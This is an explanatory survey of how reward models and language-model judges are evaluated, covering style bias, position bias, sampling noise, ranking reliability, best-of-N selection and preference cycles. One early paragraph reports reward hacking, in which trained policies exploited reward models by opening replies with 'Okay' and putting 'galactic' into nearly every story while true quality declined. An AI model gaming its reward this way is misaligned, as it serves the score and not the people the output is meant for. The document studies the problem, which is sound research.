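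Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on extra pairs in which the worse response had one of the unwanted styles. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), and by only 3.4 points for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models had not favoured these styles more than people did and the training overcorrected. Developers should therefore measure what people prefer before training a model to dislike a style.

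Tests with a fixed list of styles can miss other biases, which training a policy against the reward model can expose. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained policies with two scalar Bradley–Terry models, one for clinical counselling and one for creative writing. Over 200 training steps, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and few researchers would have thought to test for that bias. The reward models' scores kept rising, while quality on separate benchmarks first improved and then declined.

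## Swapping the order and asking again

A judge's verdict can change in two ways even when the wording of its input stays the same. A pairwise judge may have position bias, meaning that it favours whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second, so its verdict reverses when the responses are swapped. A generative judge that samples its text may also give different verdicts on exactly the same input, which is called sampling noise.

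An ordinary scalar reward model gives the same judgement when the responses are swapped or the comparison is repeated, because it scores each response separately and without sampling. Rounding differences between computers can shift the last decimals of its scores, but this matters only when two scores are almost equal.

Position bias and sampling noise come from separate design choices. PairRM, the small comparator from the apples example, takes both responses as input but does no sampling, so it can have position bias but not sampling noise. A generative judge that grades one response at a time can have sampling noise but no bias towards the first response. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that such judges favour certain positions in the list of possible scores, so order can still affect their grades.

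### Telling order from chance

*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) separated the effect of order from run-to-run variation in four open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The models judged pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a test whose questions have objectively correct answers. They wrote brief reasoning before each verdict and always took the most probable token. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, so order caused all of the 19 to 47 changes, depending on the model, that occurred when the responses were swapped.

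On the full set of 534 pairs, swapping the order of the responses reversed between 31% and 50% of verdicts. The judges' original verdicts were right 60% to 69% of the time when the swap didn't change them, but only 47% to 51% of the time when it did. A flip is therefore a useful warning that the original verdict is about as likely to be wrong as right.

Recent large models are much less sensitive to the order of the responses. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked seven language models to compare two responses to each of 439 user questions. They sent each original prompt twice and the swapped version once, then subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after the swap. The difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two judges from 2024. It was at most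 6 for the five judges from 2026, which include GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Repetition alone changed between 2% and 9% of the 2026 judges' verdicts on such questions, so sampling noise may now matter as much as order for some of them.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which read both responses but output a probability for each option instead of text. Six repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on these questions. All eight still had position bias, of up to 24 points, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order. Two of them derive from Qwen3.8-27B, one of the five 2026 judges with little position bias. The conversion seems to bring the bias back, but the experiment can't show whether the cause is the extra training, the missing explanation or the way the verdict is read out.

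A judge can therefore be highly repeatable and still have a strong position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen3 8B had the highest repeatability of any judge, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but one slot's share of the wins was 19 percentage points away from an even split. If every comparison has a winner, at least 38% of its verdicts must have flipped when the order was swapped. Only flipped pairs can make the split uneven, because they give both wins to the same slot, while a pair with a stable verdict gives one win to each.

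The direction of the bias depends on the task as well as the judge. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality. When swapping changed its verdict, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on readability and 3% of the time on essays. Claude Haiku 4.5 had little position bias on chatbot answers in *Reliability without Validity*, but when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), 908 verdicts depended on the order, and 794 of those favoured the second summary. A developer therefore can't correct position bias by applying the same handicap to one position on every task.

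### Fifty runs of the same comparison

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how much verdicts vary across repeated samples. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two responses to each of 29 questions, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. They repeated each comparison 50 times at a temperature of 1, and also scored every response separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. Both sets of responses were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4.

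In this study, a question's flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6% because a minority of questions caused most of the instability. Each judge exceeded 20% on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on one. A rate above 50% is possible because ties count as a third outcome. The chance that two random runs disagree is higher than the flip rate. At a flip rate of 14%, it is 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24%.

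The gap between the two responses' average scores was small, averaging 0.19 points across the 29 questions for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 points for GPT-4.1-mini. The judges still usually named a winner when they compared the responses directly, and on many questions the winner changed from run to run. The study concludes that pairwise judging can make a negligible difference look like a win.

But the separate scores were noisy too, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between runs for the same response. Under the earlier flip formula, with s = 0.6, two single scores would put the responses in the wrong order 34% of the time when d = 0.36 and 41% of the time when d = 0.19. Whole-number grades would turn many of these errors into ties, but a tie doesn't identify the better response either. The separate scores look steady in this experiment largely because each average covers 50 runs.

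Some of the flips may also come from position bias, because the response order varied at random between runs. A judge that always picked the first response would have a flip rate of about 50% even without sampling noise. At temperature 0, the average flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, but GPT-4.1-mini still had a 50% rate on one question. The study attributes this to small numerical differences in the provider's system. If the order still varied in these runs, position bias would explain the result equally well.

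The study also reports a significant position bias for GPT-4o-mini, which chose response A in most runs on 21 of the 29 questions. However, GPT-4o-mini had also written every response A, so it may have been favouring its own answers.

Taking a majority vote over several runs reduces sampling noise. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time, the majority of three runs about 90%, and the majority of 11 runs 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%.

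### Why more questions do not settle disagreements between judges

A leaderboard averages verdicts over many questions, so it can be reliable even when single verdicts are not. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured how reliable such averages are. Nine language models each scored the answers of 42 systems three times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The systems were 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. The questions came from three sets of chatbot prompts (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a fourth set that Anand had selected to separate strong systems from weak ones.

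Anand divides the variation in the scores into parts. Some systems are better overall, and S is the variance from these differences. Some systems do unusually well on particular questions (Q), and some judges favour particular systems (J). The remainder (R) includes sampling noise. Strict judges and hard questions do not affect the ranking, because every system faces the same ones. With n questions and m judges, each asked once, the reliability of the ranking is

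S / (S + Q/n + J/m + R/(nm)).

A value near 1 means that other questions and judges of the same kind would rank the systems almost identically. Adding questions shrinks Q/n and R/(nm) towards zero but leaves J/m unchanged, so with one judge, reliability can approach but not exceed S/(S + J). If S is 3 and J is 2, this limit is 0.60. It rises to 0.75 with two judges and 0.88 with five.

More questions don't help with J because each judge's preferences are consistent, so extra questions would only measure how that judge weighs different qualities more precisely. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models compare pairs of responses overall and on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the separate qualities (leaving out two judges with severe position bias). In one example, 19 judges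 agreed that one home-workout plan was more specific, and nearly all found the other more insightful, but they split 11 to 8 on which was better. The estimated weights for each quality differed between judges, but each judge's weights stayed nearly the same when estimated again from other data.

The table shows the single-judge ceilings for separate scores and the number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions and three runs per judge.

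| Questions | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed (nine-judge data) | Judges needed (six-judge data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 | 3 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |

Anand's main result uses the six current judges. The other three are a deliberately weak model, an older one, and a copy of another judge from a different provider. The ceiling also depends on the grading instructions. MT-Bench's ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched systems, questions and judges when the judges used its own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers.

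Anand had four judges compare each of 12 systems against GPT-4o-mini on 24 questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. The ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1. Judges that disagree about an answer's score seem to agree much more about whether it beats a particular alternative.

This strongly supports pairwise judging over the generic 0–5 scale with the nine-judge panel, but the support is weaker when all the judges are current models. The pairwise test covered fewer systems and used a different panel. Without the 2023 models, the interval for the pairwise ceiling extends down to 0.82, and current judges reached 0.92 and 0.93 with separate scores on two of the question sets.

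Pairwise judging also introduced position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, and the advantage reached 25 points for one system. Always placing a new system first would raise its win rate by about 4.3 points compared with a balanced test. That is more than half the median improvement of 7.0 points in the 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected.

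Caching nearly hid the sampling noise in this study. The service that passed requests to the judges stored their replies, and at first it returned a stored copy for 99.8% of the repeated requests. If Anand had not noticed this, the judges would have appeared perfectly repeatable.

### Single verdicts and averages

*The Coin Flip Judge?* found that pairwise verdicts often change, while Anand found that pairwise rankings are highly reliable. These results are compatible, because averaging over many questions can turn unreliable verdicts into a reliable ranking. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of preferring the better system's answer on each question, independently of the others, and so a 40% chance of being wrong. Over 100 questions, the better system's win rate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points, so the chance that it falls below 50% is about 2%.

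The two studies also differed in how close the compared responses were in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the two responses in each pair were almost equally good. Anand's pairwise test included systems from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4-mini, with win rates between 10% and 87%, and systems that far apart are easy to rank. Close systems remain hard to separate, even with many questions. Using separate scores from one judge, Anand estimated that two neighbouring systems in the top ten would come out in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time. When one judge compared pairs in both orders on 805 questions, a difference in win rate had to be about 9.8 points to be distinguishable from noise.

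A reliable ranking can still be wrong, since judges may share a bias. On a set of news summaries, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the rank correlation with human experts only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Choosing the best of several responses

Best-of-N selection can't rely on averages over prompts, because the judge must find the best response to each one. In March 2026, Landesberg tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses with reference quality scores, and GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100.

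Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain over choosing at random, even though its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, which developers might consider good enough. For example, if the best response is worth 0.90 and a random one averages 0.74, a judge that achieves 21% of the gain picks responses worth about 0.77.

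The correlation was misleading because most of the variation in scores was between prompts (74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference scores). A judge can get a good overall correlation by recognising that some prompts receive worse answers than others, even if it can't rank the answers to any one prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs, which often left the choice to chance.

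Pairwise judging improved the choices in some tests and made them worse in others.

| Test | Judge | Gain achieved, separate scores (%) | Gain achieved, pairwise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1 | 61.2 |
| Best of four, 3,741 prompts, some comparisons missing | GPT-5 | 20.7 | 51.3 |
| Best of four, 100 prompts, all six comparisons | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2 | 12.3 |
| Best of four, 40 prompts, all six comparisons | GPT-5 | 79.8 | 68.6 |

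The best-of-two test is the largest, although 500 of its pairs include a deliberately unhelpful response that is easy to reject. The two tests that compare all six pairs are the most realistic for best-of-four selection, but they are small. When GPT-5 scored responses separately, it achieved 79.8% of the gain in the 40-prompt test but only about 21% in the larger tests, so the 40 prompts can't be typical. Both six-pair tests also compare each pair only once, so position bias within a pair could not cancel out. The results support pairwise judging for choosing between two responses but are inconclusive for choosing among four.

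The choice of judge also had a large effect. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, separate scores from Llama 3.3 70B achieved 18.6% of the possible gain, while those from GPT-5.2 achieved 69.4%.

In another 500-prompt test, scoring each response five times and averaging the results reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. This suggests that averaging broke many of the ties in favour of a worse response.

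### What swapping and averaging remove

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders. If the judge gives probabilities, the procedure has three steps:

1. Put A first and record the probability that the judge picks A, for example 0.65.
2. Put B first and record the probability that the judge picks A, for example 0.45.
3. Average the two probabilities. The result is 0.55, so A wins narrowly.

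In this example, the judge has an underlying preference of 0.55 for A and adds 0.10 to whichever response comes first, so a single run would favour whichever response came first. Averaging the two runs cancels the bonus, because it helps A once and hurts it once. Even if the bias is not a fixed bonus, the average can't depend on the order, because it always includes both orders. For the typed decision models, Lukassen and colleagues found that averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

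Many judges return only a letter. A response then wins if the judge picks it in both orders, and a split result counts as a tie. In the example, the most likely letters are A in the first order and B in the second, so the result is a tie and the slight preference for A is lost. In *WARP* (2026), which used this method to compare generated answers, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties in 46% of cases, though some of these may be genuine. A judge that always picks the first response would tie on every pair, so swapping would remove its bias without showing which response is better.

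Swapping does not remove sampling noise. The judge in the earlier example, which picks A 70% of the time in either order, would still give split verdicts 42% of the time, which would look like position bias. It would also pick B in both orders 9% of the time. Repeating each order several times distinguishes sampling noise from position bias, as does reading the probabilities of the verdict letters directly when the judge writes no critique.

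Repeating the comparison in only one order does not remove position bias. In the three-step example, the judge picks B 55% of the time when B comes first. The more runs are made in that order, the more likely a majority vote is to choose B, even though the average over both orders favours A. The runs need to be split equally between the two orders.

Swapping the order also doesn't remove biases towards features of the responses themselves. A judge that favours a confident tone or extra length will favour it in both orders. Swapping has no effect on lasting disagreements between judges either; only a larger panel can average those out.

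For a leaderboard, a developer can avoid the second run by placing each system first on half of the questions, which cancels the average advantage of the first slot in the win rate. This doesn't correct the individual verdicts, so it is not enough for best-of-N selection. When a judge ranks four responses in a single prompt, there are 24 possible orders, and running only two of them is not enough to correct for position.

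Shaik and colleagues tried to predict which comparisons need a second run. They trained a simple classifier on the judge's internal activity just before its first verdict. Given one comparison that flips and one that does not, the classifier told them apart correctly 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. This was 6 to 11 points better than a classifier that used the judge's stated confidence, its letter probabilities, its choice and the lengths of the responses. The method requires access to the judge's internals, so it does not work with closed models. The researchers did not test how many second runs it would save.

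## Transitivity and preference cycles

A developer needs consistent verdicts to choose the best of several responses or to rank several chatbots. In a preference cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no response is best.

As noted earlier, a scalar reward model can't produce a cycle among responses to one prompt. The proof takes two lines:

If A beats B and B beats C, then s(A) > s(B) and s(B) > s(C).

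It follows that s(A) > s(C), so C does not beat A.

The proof assumes that each response keeps the same score in every comparison. A generative judge that samples its grades can break this assumption if it regrades both responses for each comparison. For example, A might get 8 against B's 7, B might get 7 against C's 6, and C might then get 8 against A's 7, which completes a cycle. Grading each response once and reusing the grade prevents cycles, although the resulting order can still be wrong.

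Published rates of transitivity violations depend heavily on how studies treat ties. Suppose responses A, B and C score 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2, and a developer counts any gap below 0.5 as a tie. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but A beats C. Many studies count this as a violation of transitivity, although it is not a cycle.

### How many cycles come from noise

The three pairwise comparisons among three responses have eight possible outcomes. Six give a ranking, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A judge that picks each winner at random therefore produces a cycle 25% of the time.

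Judges with a clear ranking produce some cycles too, if they sample their verdicts. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Each preference corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Odds multiply under this model, so the odds of A over C are 81 to 1, and the judge picks C over A once in 82 comparisons. The chance of a cycle is

0.9 × 0.9 × 1/82 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 81/82 ≈ 0.02.

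The table repeats the calculation for other preferences.

| A over B, and B over C (%) | A over C (%) | Chance of a cycle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 60 | 69 | 22 |
| 70 | 84 | 15 |
| 80 | 94 | 8 |
| 90 | 99 | 2 |

Many published rates fall within this range. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), the Amherst study of restyled responses, also reports intransitive preferences on UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with several responses each. The rates were 10.8% of samples for Llama-3-8B and 7.6% for Llama-3-70B. A judge with a single ranking would reach the same rates through noise alone if it preferred the higher-ranked of two neighbouring responses about 76% or 80% of the time, respectively. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates on long answers to questions of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Noise would produce even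 the highest of these rates if the judge preferred the higher-ranked neighbour 70% of the time.

Repeating each comparison can separate noise from a real cycle. If the judge with 70% preferences and one ranking compares each pair 15 times and the majority decides, its chance of a cycle drops from 15% to about 0.3%. For a judge that picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time, the same procedure raises the chance of a cycle from 37% to 86%.

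A Bradley–Terry judge with independent verdicts is equally likely to produce a cycle in either direction, which is why the two terms in the calculation above are equal. If A–B–C–A occurs much more often than the reverse, noise around a single set of scores can't explain the difference.

### Hard and soft violations

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers in pairs. For each instruction, the judge compared answers from three chatbots. To limit position bias and noise, Xu and colleagues ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the probabilities.

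Their hard measure is the share of instructions on which the three preferences contradict each other. An average between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie. The measure treats near misses and severe contradictions alike. If a judge assigns probability 1 to A beating B and to B beating C, the violation counts the same whether its probability for A beating C is 0 or 0.47.

The soft measure shows how large the contradiction is. For each of the three pairs, it uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict the preference from the other two pairs, then measures how far the prediction is from the actual preference. The measure is zero if all three predictions are exact. The same method works for win rates averaged over all instructions. For instance, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would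 also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo actually won 72%, so the strengths of the preferences are inconsistent even though the order of the three models is consistent.

The table shows the hard measure for four sets of chatbots, with and without the tie band.

| Gaps between the three chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties (%) | GPT-4-Turbo, without (%) | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties (%) | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without (%) |
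|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| Large, then small | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Small, then large | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| Both small | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences violated transitivity most often when all three chatbots were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's violation rate was above 20% in every case, but nearly all of its violations disappear without the tie band. Its position bias was so strong that averaging the two orders often left a preference near 0.5. Its remaining preferences were almost perfectly transitive, which Xu and colleagues attribute to other fixed biases, such as favoring longer answers.

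Xu and colleagues also tried six prompts with GPT-4-Turbo on the three closest chatbots.

| Prompt | Violations with tie band (of 805) | Violations without (of 805) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict only, with a checklist | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning first, with a checklist | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning first, ties allowed | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning first, with a checklist, ties allowed | 193 | 139 |

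Asking for reasoning roughly doubled the violations, even though it made the judge's verdicts more consistent between the two orders. The averaging may be partly responsible. A direct verdict can have a probability like 0.6, while a verdict that follows written reasoning usually has a probability near 0 or 1. If two such near-certain verdicts differ between the two orders, their average is close to 0.5, and the comparison becomes a tie or is decided by a tiny difference.

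Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is only one cause of transitivity violations, because some remain on instructions where swapping the answers changes no preference. But with the plain prompt, there was just one violation among the 217 such instructions, compared with 67 among the other 588. With checklist reasoning and ties, there were ten among 181 such instructions, which is better evidence for a second cause.

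### Leaderboards with one baseline

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often they beat one fixed baseline model. If preferences fit a single scale, any baseline should give the same ranking. Xu and colleagues tested this by using each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings matched in 61% of positions.

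The averaged win rates contained no cycles between whole models, so these shifts came from soft violations like the 68% and 72% above, which are enough to swap two models with similar win rates. Some swaps would probably occur even with a perfect judge, since a win rate over 805 instructions has sampling error. A cycle appeared when the researchers used a single comparison in a random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

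Their remedy is a round-robin tournament in which every model is compared with every other, and a Bradley–Terry fit converts the results into one score per model. Ranking the models by score prevents cycles in the ranking, although the judge's preferences may still contain them. With a correction for answer length, the tournament raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%. For 20 models, this means that 13 of the 190 pairs were in the wrong order, down from 17. Without the length correction, the tournament reduced the number from 35 to 30. The length correction alone reduced the number of misplaced pairs in AlpacaEval's ranking from 35 to 17, a much larger improvement than the tournament's.

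A round-robin tournament of 20 models needs 190 matches, while comparing the others with one fixed baseline model needs only 19. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of matches by choosing opponents as in a Swiss chess tournament. A new model first plays a random opponent, then repeatedly plays the model whose estimated strength is closest to its own. It needs about log₂ M matches to join a leaderboard of M models, or about five for 20 models. The resulting rankings agreed with the human ranking almost as well as those from the full tournament.

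### Violations that come from ties

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of transitivity violation in *TrustJudge*. In a circular violation, A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. In a tie violation, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie. Most of the violations they found involve ties, and Brocai and Becker put the share at 85–90%.

Some of the ties in this experiment come from the method, because the standard procedure records a tie whenever swapping the order of the responses changes the judge's verdict.

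Wang and colleagues measure the share of sets of four or five responses that contain at least one violation. On questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, this share is much higher than the share of triples with a violation would be.

| Judge | Sets of four, standard (%) | Sets of four, TrustJudge (%) | Sets of five, standard (%) | Sets of five, TrustJudge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4 | 8.1 | 54.7 | 17.8 |
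| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 | 3.8 | 37.0 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o | 11.7 | 2.8 | 24.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2 | 1.9 | 15.2 | 4.4 |

A set of four contains four triples, so the rate per triple is at least a quarter of the rate per set. For GPT-4o, that minimum is 2.9%.

TrustJudge reduces ties by combining the probabilities from both orders, as in the averaging method described earlier, but it adds a tie as a third possible outcome.

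Part of the improvement is automatic, because fewer ties leave fewer chances for a tie violation. If A beats C and both tie with B, breaking each tie with a coin toss would give a consistent ranking three times out of four. But coin tosses would also create cycles among responses that had all tied, so random tie-breaking might not match TrustJudge's results. Agreement with human-checked labels rose from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B. This measure also favours a method with fewer ties, since a tie counts as wrong when the label is a win for one response.

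Wang and colleagues also compared each judge's direct comparisons with the ranking implied by its 1–5 scores. The two conflicted on 23% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and 28% for GPT-4o, including pairs where only one method gave a tie. A ranking based on scores is always transitive, but the same model's direct comparisons may contradict much of it.

Violations also tend to cluster in a few prompts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had four language models compare eight systems' summaries of 30 news articles. Between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples violated transitivity, depending on the judge, but for every judge the median article had no violations. A few articles, mostly ones with summaries of similar quality, accounted for nearly all the violations. A judge with a low average violation rate can therefore still have no usable ranking on some prompts.

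### Filtering a judge's training data

Developers often train a small pairwise judge on a larger judge's verdicts, and the small judge may also learn the contradictions in them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ELSPR*, with Qwen2.5-Max as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student.

They draw the verdicts on each question as a graph, with an arrow for each win and a two-way arrow for each tie. A group of responses is tangled if you can follow arrows from any member to any other and at least one pair in the group is not a tie. With Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, 68% of responses belonged to a tangled group.

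That figure overstates the inconsistency. If a judge ranks seven responses perfectly, except that it calls the best and the worst a tie, the arrows connect all seven in a loop. The measure is then 100%, although 20 of the 21 verdicts fit one ranking. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) instead uses the minimum number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent order, with ties allowed. In this example, that number is one.

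To clean the training data, Yu and colleagues rank the responses in each tangled group by number of wins and discard every verdict that disagrees with the ranking. This leaves about 80% of the data. When students were trained on the full data, 64.3% of responses were in tangled groups. Training on the cleaned data lowered this to 50.5%, which is below the teacher's rate. Removing a random 20% of the data had almost no effect, so the improvement depends on which verdicts the filter removes.

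The filter may work partly by reducing position bias. If the teacher's choice changes when two responses swap places, its two verdicts contradict each other, and the filter must discard at least one. The cleaned data made the student much more consistent but hardly more accurate, as its agreement with human labellers rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%.

### Do violations spoil the ranking?

Brocai and Becker object that most inconsistency does little harm because it occurs between texts with similar scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict between two texts changes the log-probability of the data by the gap between their scores. If the gap is 0.1, the reversal is almost as likely as the original verdict and barely affects the fitted ranking. If the gap is 4, the reversal is strong evidence of a mistake, and a few such mistakes can move a text far up or down the ranking.

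They illustrate this with simulated judges that all agree with a human on exactly 60% of pairs and differ only in whether they disagree on close pairs or distant ones. The more of a judge's disagreements fall on distant pairs, the worse its final ranking, even though its pairwise agreement stays at 60%.

They then tested six real judges on 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for readability, and 200 student essays with human grades. They again counted verdicts that changed with the order as ties. None of the judges produced a strict cycle on either set. Between 4% and 29% of triples violated transitivity, mostly because A tied with B and B with C while A and C did not tie.

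This pattern can be reasonable. If a judge can't distinguish texts one step apart but can distinguish texts two steps apart, it should call each neighbouring pair a tie and still pick a winner between the outer two. The finding of zero strict cycles also depends on the scoring rule, which counts every order-dependent verdict as a tie and so keeps it from forming part of a strict cycle.

Gemma-3-4B was the most inconsistent judge. On the readability texts, it kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs after a swap, and 27% of its triples violated transitivity. Its ranking still correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.68, about the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69, although GPT-5.4-nano kept 78% of its verdicts.

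Across all judges and both sets of texts, Brocai and Becker checked which measures predict an accurate ranking.

| Measure | Correlation with ranking accuracy | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Order consistency on all pairs | 0.56 | no |
| Order consistency on the closest quarter of pairs | 0.25 | no |
| Order consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs | 0.90 | yes |
| Share of intransitive triples | −0.61 | no |

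The results support testing only whether a judge contradicts itself on pairs that people consider far apart in quality, which is narrower than the usual test. But the correlations rest on only 12 data points, from six judges that each appear twice. That is too few to show that a correlation of −0.61 is just chance, so transitivity may still be a useful warning sign. The judges are small models, and both sets consist of educational texts, whose quality varies widely. Leading chatbots often give answers of similar quality, and Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when comparing them. Unlike counting cycles, the narrower test also requires human ratings, to identify which pairs are far apart.

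### When people's preferences form a cycle

A cycle can be a fault in the judge, but it can also accurately summarise what a group of people prefer. Suppose three labellers rank three responses.

| Labeller | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chloe | C | A | B |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each labeller is consistent. Ana ranks A above B above C, Ben ranks B above C above A, and Chloe ranks C above A above B. Two of the three labellers therefore prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

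A scalar reward model can't represent these majorities, because its scores always produce a consistent ranking. If it learns from all three pairs equally, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison, when the true figure is 67%. Any other scores would contradict at least one majority. The scores also depend on how often the labellers compare each pair. If they compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the best fit puts A first, C second and B last, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

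A general preference model avoids this problem by predicting P(A beats B) directly from both responses, without requiring a difference between two scores. One way to build such a model is to represent each response as a direction instead of a point on a line:

P(A beats B) = logistic function of k × sin(angle from A to B).

If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the angles from A to B, B to C and C back to A are all 120°. With k = 0.80, the formula gives a probability of 67% for each step, which matches the three labellers. Swapping two responses reverses the sign of the angle, so the two probabilities always add up to 100%. The model is therefore order-consistent by construction but can be intransitive. A version with more dimensions can combine an ordinary ranking with several cycles.

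Pairwise comparators such as PairRM, and generative judges that read both responses, can also produce cycles, because their verdicts don't have to fit one scale. When preferences form a cycle, no response is best, so the developer needs another rule for choosing one, and a policy in training could keep moving from A to C to B and back to A. One rule is to choose at random, with probabilities set so that no single response beats the random choice more than half the time. For the three labellers, that means picking A, B and C equally often.

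A scalar model's scores guarantee a transitive ranking on each prompt, but the paradox can still arise across prompts, which take the place of the labellers. Suppose the model scores the answers of three chatbots, A, B and C, to three prompts. A can beat B on two of the prompts, B can beat C on two, and C can beat A on two. A leaderboard that counts wins would then contain a cycle. Ranking the chatbots by their average scores over the same prompts avoids this.

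### Several rankings in one model

A single language model might behave like a group of labellers. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. The models had to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city, and the isotope with the longer half-life.

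The test looks for a weaker fault than a cycle. If a model's answers come from one ranking plus independent noise, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models fell below this minimum more often than independent noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. In one full cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

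Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of several rankings, chosen at random. In most cases, it predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. The extra rankings may reflect recurring factual confusion rather than different values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The researchers also note that correlated noise could produce similar patterns. None of the tasks involved judging responses.

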